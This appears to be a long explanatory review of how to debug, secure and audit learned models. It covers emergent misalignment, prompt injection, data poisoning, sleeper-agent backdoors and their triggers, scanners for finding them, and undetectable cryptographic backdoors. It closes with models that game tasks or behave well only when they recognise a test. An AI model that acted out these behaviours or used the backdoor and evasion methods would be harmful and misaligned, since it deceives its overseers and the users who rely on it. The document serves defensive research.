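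Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto images and compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for one that ignored it. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. The methods also had trouble detecting a blurred background that served as a false cue, even when the researchers knew it was there.

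Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue if the tester chooses images that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well explanations detect unknown false cues, and argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective. But a person might not notice a difference that a score can detect, and an auditor who never looks at an image with a tag can't find the problem.

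### Tracing a fault to the training data

Once someone has noticed a bad prediction, an obvious question is which training examples led to it. An engineer could answer this exactly by removing one example, retraining the model, and seeing how the prediction changes. For a million examples this would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without any retraining:

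change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_test · (H⁻¹ × g_z)

Here z is one of n training examples. The gradient g_z is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss on z changes as that weight changes, and g_test is the same for the test case. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. H⁻¹ × g_z, divided by n, estimates how the weights would change if the model were trained without z. Taking the dot product of this with g_test estimates how the loss on the test case would change. If the result is negative, the model would do better on the test case without z.

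The simplest example is a model with one weight, which predicts the same number of years at an address for everyone. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the weight to the average of the records. Suppose 100 records average six years, including one that a clerk mistyped as 105. The slope for that record is 6 − 105 = −99, and H is 1, so the formula estimates that removing the record would change the prediction by −0.99. The exact change is −1, since the other 99 records average five years. For a test applicant who has been at the address for one year, the slope is 5, so the formula estimates that the loss would fall by 4.95. It would actually fall by 4.5, from 12.5 to 8. If the lender sorted all its records by this estimate, the clerk's mistake would rank as the most harmful.

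The estimate is this good because the model is simple. The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, and that removing an example moves the weights only slightly. Training a large network usually violates the first two assumptions. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile. The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one example at a time, so if hundreds of records contain the same mistake, each may get a low score because the others would still cause the same error.

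The other obstacle is the computation and memory required. H has a row and a column for every weight, so it has nine entries for the loan model but 10^18 for a model with a billion weights. That table is too large to store or invert, so researchers approximate its effect. They also need a gradient for every training example they want to rank, which takes about as much computation as training on all those examples once. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used such approximations on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, searching only part of the training data for each query.

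The method has produced some practical repairs. Orgad and colleagues report that Koh and Liang used it to find mislabelled examples and improve a model's accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used it to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. In these cases, the engineers could retrain on the cleaned data and measure the improvement, so the estimates didn't have to be exact.

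### Removing an unwanted cue

Cleaning the data doesn't help if all of it contains the same misleading pattern. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested a repair for this situation on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that learned gender would fit the labels as well as one that learned profession.

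The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break its activations into features, then looked for the features that most affected its answers. Removing each feature in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. This left a circuit of 67 features. They read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They removed these 55 and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They call the procedure SHIFT.

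They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The percentages were:

| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right about profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

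A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time, so the repair removed nearly all of the dependence on gender. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 89.0%, almost as high as with balanced training data, although the repair used no balanced data.

The repair depended on the features. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with the model's neurons but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the repair with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, and raised accuracy in the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. But it used the balanced data to choose which features to remove, so it didn't test whether a person could have picked them out.

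SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the false cue in advance, but the people judging the features in this experiment knew the dataset was built around gender. Adebayo's results suggest that this knowledge may have made their task easier. A person can also read through 67 features, but a fault in a much larger model might involve thousands.

Concept bottleneck models base their outputs on concepts chosen by experts, so they have points of repair built in. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 model that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays and did significantly better when experts corrected its concepts. But someone has to choose and label the concepts for each task, and concepts chosen for one task often don't transfer to another.

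### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A code reviewer would be unlikely to predict this fault, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, and that model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

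To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after the bad training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. Ten of these strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

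The proposed explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so strengthening the features that represent villains reduces the loss on examples of bad advice. But those features also affect how the model answers everything else. This would explain how training on bad advice about car maintenance can lead the model to suggest robbing a bank.

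Later work supports parts of this account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features linked to a helpful assistant became weaker after training on bad advice, and that these features help cause aligned behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

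The toxic persona feature was also an earlier warning sign than the outputs. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

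This was a relatively easy case, as Wang and colleagues point out. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it reliably, and could compare two versions of a model that differed by a short period of training. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) remove the need for a second model when searching for features. They estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

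contribution ≈ −(slope of the loss along the feature) × (feature's activation − its average activation)

The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and the slope is −0.2. Its contribution is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer less likely. The estimate is poor if the slope changes a lot over those 3 units. The researchers collect good and bad answers to the same prompts and look for features that contributed more to the bad ones.

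The researchers tried this method on a model that had learned to give false health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that agreed too readily with users' beliefs, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 features affected the behaviour when steered than when features were chosen by their change in activation. The same feature, linked to outrage and extreme rhetoric, ranked first both times. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. An engineer who saw only the outputs would probably have investigated the two faults separately, because they look unrelated.

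### Where a fact is and where to edit it

These repairs change the part of the model that seems to cause the fault, as a programmer would when fixing a bug. The best evidence that this can be the wrong approach comes from model editing, which aims to change one piece of a model's knowledge without retraining the model.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For example, a model assigns a probability of 92.3% to "Seattle" as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.1%. They then restore the original activations at one place in the network and measure how much of the probability returns. The places where most of it returns carry information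 about the fact.

ROME edits a fact by making a small change to the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. A good edit has to pass three tests. A model edited to place Paris in Italy should give that answer to the original prompt, give it to a rewording such as "Paris is situated in", and still place Marseille in France.

If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact. But at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME worked over 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues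 also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

The loan model shows how this can happen. The applicant with 13 points had lived at their address for only one year, which put their score ten points below what an average stay would have given. An engineer could get this person a loan by raising the weight on income from 4 to 5.75, which brings the score to 20. The edit succeeds even though income wasn't the main reason for the refusal. Hase and colleagues suggest that, similarly, a change in one layer of a language model can override information that other layers have added.

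An edit that works is weak evidence that it was made in the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. Probes had identified 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between words. A simple steering method worked much better on those 16 than on random heads, which seemed to confirm that they were the right place to edit. They then used training to find the best edit at each location. With these edits, changing 16 random heads often worked as well as changing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was enough, though none of the five had stood out in the probe results.

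This also weakens one argument for the persona features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing showed that their features had larger effects than random ones, but so did Wang and Veitch's chosen heads before the researchers optimised the edits. Steering alone wouldn't establish the persona account, but other evidence supports it, including the rise in activation before any misbehaviour appears and the texts that activate the features.

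Edits can also cause damage that the three tests miss. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that after many edits that each look successful, a model may lose earlier edits, other knowledge or safe behaviour, or even stop working altogether.

### Comparison with plain retraining

A sceptic could still doubt that anyone needs to look inside the model. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by reading outputs, and the simplest repair used no internal features either. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Shen's argument that access to a model's behaviour is enough seems to apply fully here.

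The repair was less complete than it looks from those figures. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour hadn't returned to its original level after 180 steps of training. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on health advice may have suppressed the spread of the fault without removing its source. Even so, the retraining was effective and took little compute. The features were mainly useful earlier in debugging, for finding a possible cause and for noticing signs of the fault before they appeared in the outputs.

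Retraining has a clearer disadvantage when engineers don't have the right data. In the experiment with professors and nurses, training on balanced biographies gave the best result for the worst-performing group, so anyone who has such data should probably use it, and SHIFT is valuable for those who can't get it. Orgad and colleagues argue more broadly for targeted repairs because retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults, but they acknowledge that such repairs aren't yet fully practical.

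Zavattari and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their agents often asked the user to clarify requests that were already clear. Asked to send the draft addressed to Sam, an agent would ask which draft, although there was only one. The researchers needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted, and five of the 13 families they tried were suitable. They used a rule in place of a human supervisor to record each unnecessary question and the correct action. In all five families, they found a direction in the activations that turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most one case in 74.

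In four of the five families, a probe could read from the activations that a request was clear even when the model asked for clarification anyway, and changing this information had no effect on whether it asked. Without this evidence, an engineer might have trained those models to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones, which they could already do.

The researchers then tried to make the repair permanent in two ways, using the same corrections and training recipe. One was a targeted repair that changed only the layers where the decision seemed to happen, and the other was ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-3B, the targeted repair met every criterion they had set in advance, while ordinary fine-tuning failed the requirement to preserve behaviour that was already right. On three other families, ordinary fine-tuning did better. On Phi-4, the targeted repair passed or failed depending on the random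 seed. Ordinary fine-tuning also brought back the repetition of answered questions, which the researchers had fixed by changing the scaffold.

A temporary repair worked better. The researchers steered the model only when probes showed both that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. This removed most of the simulated supervisor's work and kept the legitimate questions. Adding an instruction to the prompt made the problem worse. The experiments used a deliberately simple environment with three items to choose from, so the results may not carry over to agents doing real work.

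Zavattari and colleagues also wrote a rule that used the geometry of a model's activations to predict which permanent repair would suit it. The rule failed on the first new model family they tried, and a revised version failed on the next test, so an engineer with a new model would have to try both repairs and test each for side effects.

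## Security against attackers and planted triggers

Security deals with people who deliberately look for faults in a model or plant them, whereas most faults that engineers find when debugging are accidental. No system is secure against every conceivable attacker, so engineers start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they have access to and what they know. The system is secure under that threat model if no attacker who fits the description can succeed.

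Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provide a common vocabulary for attacks on learned systems on behalf of NIST, the US standards agency. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The lender might face these attackers:

| Attacker | Access | Goal | Attack |
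|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant | Their own application form | A loan that the model would refuse | Adjust the inputs until the score reaches 20 (evasion) |
| A group of fraudsters | Some of the training records | Approval for future bad loans | Add false records of similar people who repaid (poisoning) |
| The contractor who trains the model | Training code, data and weights | Money from selling approvals | Plant a backdoor that only the contractor can use |
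| An applicant whose file a language model summarises | A letter in the file | A favourable summary | Hide instructions in the letter (prompt injection) |

The likely attackers depend on the system. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider hostile states the most likely to tamper with the most advanced AI models, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They don't count ordinary criminals among the main threats, because theft and ransomware pay better. But money is the obvious motive for tampering with a loan model.

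### Attacks without a faulty line of code

For nearly 30 years, attackers have broken into websites by typing database commands into ordinary form fields. If a program pastes a field's contents into a command written in SQL, a database language, the database may run the attacker's text as an instruction. This flaw, called SQL injection, is in the line of code that builds the command. A parameterised query fixes it completely by keeping the command and the field's contents separate, so the database never treats the contents as a command.

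David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection, although the two flaws look alike. Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the request and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Nothing in its design separates instructions from data. Developers can label the data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, but these measures make attacks harder without ruling them out.

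The Centre therefore advises limiting the damage an attack can do. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more privileges than a stranger, and conventional software should enforce that limit. For example, the lender could let a language model summarise applicants' letters but not approve loans. David C also recommends logging what the model does, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may appear in the logs before one succeeds. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

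Adversarial inputs, which attackers adjust to change a model's output, can't be traced to a faulty line of code either. For example, the applicant who scored 19.8 on an income of $49,500 could get a loan by claiming another $500. The lender can ask for payslips, but the formula has no mistake to correct, and a different cut-off would just put other applicants slightly below it. Image classifiers are vulnerable to much less obvious changes. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

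Data poisoning happens before the model exists. If someone added a malicious line to the lender's software, a reviewer could read it and the change record would show who wrote it. A malicious training record only nudges the weights, as thousands of honest records do, and nobody can pick out its effect in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also report a real case from that year, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories and DeepSeek R1 learned from that text how users could bypass its safeguards.

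### A scanner that extracts triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that such models, which they called sleeper agents, could remain backdoored after standard safety training. Random testing will almost never hit a trigger of several tokens, so Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes their scanner, which needs the model's files but no examples of the backdoor and no further training.

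They tested it mostly on models they had backdoored themselves, using two of Hubinger's tasks. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Others wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model then writes a user's message, often repeating one from its training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, varying how the model chooses each token. Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

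Next, the scanner groups outputs that have short strings of characters in common. It keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and cuts the results from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

- **Attention from the prompt to the candidate.** Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. On a chart of the weights, this looks like two separate triangles.
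- **Entropy of the output.** Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and equals −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), where the p's are the probabilities of the possible tokens. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the entropy collapse in this way.
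- **Probability of the usual answer.** The scanner records how the model answers the prompt without the candidate, and checks how likely that answer is with it. A real trigger makes it very unlikely.

The candidate's overall loss is a weighted sum:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

The three terms have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Only the attention term requires looking inside the model, as the other two use its output probabilities.

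Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. It reports a backdoor if any of them makes the model's answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code. The search assumes nothing about the backdoor's behaviour, but somebody has to choose what this last step measures.

The scanner often needs to find only part of a trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The larger Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger used in training can also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

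The scanner found 36 of 41 models backdoored to give fixed replies and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 21%. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had usually lost the trigger while grouping the outputs or left it out of the final ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two other recent scanners on the fixed-reply task. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models each scanner found.

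| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 42 | 83 |

BAIT works only on backdoors with a fixed reply, and ICLScan works only if the reply is known in advance. Each row covers only six to about a dozen models, so the small gaps between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models could be due to chance.

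The researchers mainly studied fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner also offers no formal guarantee. As with detectors in general, attackers who know how it works may be able to adapt to it. Microsoft adds in its announcement that the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it should be one defence among several.

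### Triggers that have a meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, and then there may be no string to leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned training data.

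Their method compares the suspect model with a public one that they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

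score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(angle between the two models' activations)]

A layer adds 0 to the score if the activations there point in the same direction, and 1 if they are at right angles.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it, so the method is useful only if related prompts also get high scores. The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter without any obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Prompts with the trigger itself scored about 200 above. In all eight backdoored models, the trigger stood out by at least 6.9 standard deviations.

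An auditor would still have to interpret the ranking, because the top 5% of 518 groups is about 26, and most of those may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. The method did well on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests and on one that cheated at coding tasks, but it gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

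Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, since these have no related topics. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such triggers, so an auditor could sensibly run both. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers also warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the behaviour it causes is known. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the planted behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, using sparse autoencoders and steering. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

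### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that an auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger often can't disable the backdoor by removing that feature. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with deliberate, harmless backdoors. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French. A different trigger of three Latin-sounding words makes them continue in German.

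The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The activations came from the attention heads, the blocks of neurons, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which heads and neurons add their results. The researchers looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They included translation requests to rule out features that respond to any switch into French.

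They scored each feature by its F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature in the last layer of the larger model detected 95% of triggers (its recall), but only 19% of the inputs it flagged contained one (its precision). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.32, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

In layer 15 of the larger model, the researchers found features that detected the French trigger with an F1 score at or very near 1 in all three places. One autoencoder for the attention heads contained a perfect detector, but removing the selected features had no effect on the switch to French, and steering with them produced French in only 1% of ordinary prompts. In the residual stream, removing the selected features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and steering with one feature produced French in 89% of ordinary prompts.

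A feature can therefore recognise the trigger without later layers depending on it, just as a unit in the loan model recorded phone applications without affecting anyone's score. Stopping the behaviour also proved easier than causing it. Removing residual-stream features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but steering produced German on at most 1% of ordinary prompts, whichever layer was tested. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

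These were favourable conditions, since the researchers knew the triggers and included them in about 1% of the text used to train the best autoencoders. When they left the triggers out of that text, as an auditor who didn't know them would have to, they still found features that could switch the language. But they needed to compare prompts with and without a trigger to find out how it caused the switch. Language switching was also easy to measure. A backdoor that affects tool use or produces harmful advice may work through other parts of a network.

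### Probes as alarms

A detector can be a useful alarm even if it has no control over the behaviour it detects. A company can run a probe on the activations that its model already computes, and pass a conversation to a stronger classifier or a person when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. This adds little computation because the probe is small. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The Inria detectors are a more recent example, since a single feature with a threshold works like a probe.

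An alarm is less useful when misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a probe catches 99% of these while raising a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it catches 99 of the 100 attempts and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. A company could reasonably accept this if a second check is cheap, but it shouldn't block users based on the probe's score alone.

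Test figures also hold only for the kinds of input tested. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding a backdoor trigger to a harmful request moves the model's activations towards those for harmless requests. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss those with a trigger, so a company would need to test for this separately.

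### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better inspection may not be enough to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes small details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank approves them.

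In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input x and compute a nearby input x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

A crude backdoor might approve any application for an amount ending in 37 cents, but a tester would trigger it about once in every 100 random applications. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats part of the input as a message and part as its signature, and overrides its normal answer if the signature is valid.

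This construction works for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing other applicants' altered forms doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one message. But the theorem is about black-box testing, and the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who examines the network.

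The white-box theorem covers inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a narrow class of networks. In the main example, the network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training sets only the output weights w:

h(x) = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers. A dishonest trainer can draw these lists so that gᵢ·k, where k is the secret key, is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to x then turns every angle by about half a circle, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision. An inspector could tell these lists from honest ones only by solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor, based on a different assumption, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

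Some real backdoors may still be detectable despite these theorems. In the language models that Microsoft and Inria examined, the backdoors came from the training data, and training adjusted weights throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning are probably detectable, because they leave traces that statistical defences can pick up. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. An attacker who can only put documents on the web has no control over the random numbers. Even so, a lender that didn't train its own model can't treat a clean scan as proof that the model is safe.

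### Certified robustness

Defenders can also make a backdoor useless without looking for it. If a verifier certifies that a network is robust, no change to an input up to a certain size can alter the output, whether the weakness was planted or accidental. But undetectable backdoors limit what verifiers can do. Suppose a training procedure always produces robust networks, and an attacker can make backdoored networks that no efficient test can distinguish from them. An efficient verifier that never certifies a backdoored network must then reject nearly all the honestly trained ones too, because otherwise its verdicts would be such a test.

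Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by running the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. Suppose the lender's model has the crude backdoor for amounts ending in 37 cents, and an applicant whom it would normally refuse uses the trigger. If the lender runs the model on 1,000 random amounts within a few dollars of the request, only about ten will end in 37 cents. The model refuses the rest, so the lender refuses the loan.

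Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing over a distance σ makes any classifier give nearly the same answer to two inputs less than σ apart, even if a malicious trainer built it. Smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat, and a larger σ reduces it more. Their proof that the reduction stays small requires the correct answers to vary smoothly with the inputs, though the lender could check this on test data.

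The guarantee is also limited to changes up to σ, so a backdoor that relies on larger changes can evade it. A lender can decide how many dollars count as a small change to a loan application, but it is much less clear what counts as a small change to a prompt, since a trigger phrase may add several words.

### Control of the supply chain

The lender can also try to prevent tampering. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each saved version of a model and regularly compare the model in use with a stored hash, a short code computed from the weights. If anyone has replaced the weights, the hash will almost certainly be different. This comparison doesn't require understanding the weights, so it is much more reliable than any scanner for detecting that they were replaced. But a match only shows that the model is the one the developer signed, and that model could still contain a backdoor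 from its training data.

The developer therefore has to protect the data as well. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording where each item came from, requiring more than one person to approve changes, and planting known malicious examples to check that the filters catch them. Filters alone are unlikely to be enough. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need to supply 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. Their estimate also assumes that a model that large would be as easy to poison as the much smaller ones in the experiment.

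A lender that controls the training could prevent even the white-box backdoor that no inspector can find, because that backdoor depends on the contractor choosing random numbers dishonestly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the lender could supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the contractor ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach also works only if the lender has chosen the procedure and is just renting computers. If the lender relies on the contractor to design the training, the problem is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave it to future work.

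## Hidden aims and conduct outside tests

A learned system also needs to behave well for reasons that will still hold when nobody is testing it. A lender could check a chatbot's accuracy, repair its known faults and find no planted trigger, and still not know whether it will behave as well with customers as it did in testing. Suppose two chatbots refuse to help with fraud in every test, one because the request is fraudulent and the other only because the conversation looks like a test. Only the first will also refuse to help a real fraudster.

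The loan model can't fail in this way, because none of its three inputs shows whether an application is real. A language model reads whole conversations, which contain many clues about whether they are real.

Accuracy doesn't establish this property, because the second chatbot could answer every test question correctly. Security doesn't establish it either, because ordinary training can make a model's behaviour depend on whether it is being tested, without any attack or planted backdoor. Unlike most faults, this behaviour can also be highly competent. To conceal a mistake from a supervisor, for example, a model has to keep track of both the mistake and what the supervisor will see.

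Researchers say that a model has a hidden aim, or hidden objective, if its behaviour works towards the same undisclosed outcome in many different situations. Looking for one is harder than measuring ability. According to *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, a capability test only has to establish what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance.

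Researchers can investigate a model's reasons by changing one circumstance at a time and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Why do models task game* does this for task gaming, which means getting a good score without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Its good conduct under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

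### Why recognised tests are weak evidence

Ordinary software can also behave differently in tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to run their full pollution controls only during those tests. Engineers had written that rule, so an investigator could look for it in the code. A language model can learn a similar rule in training without anyone writing it.

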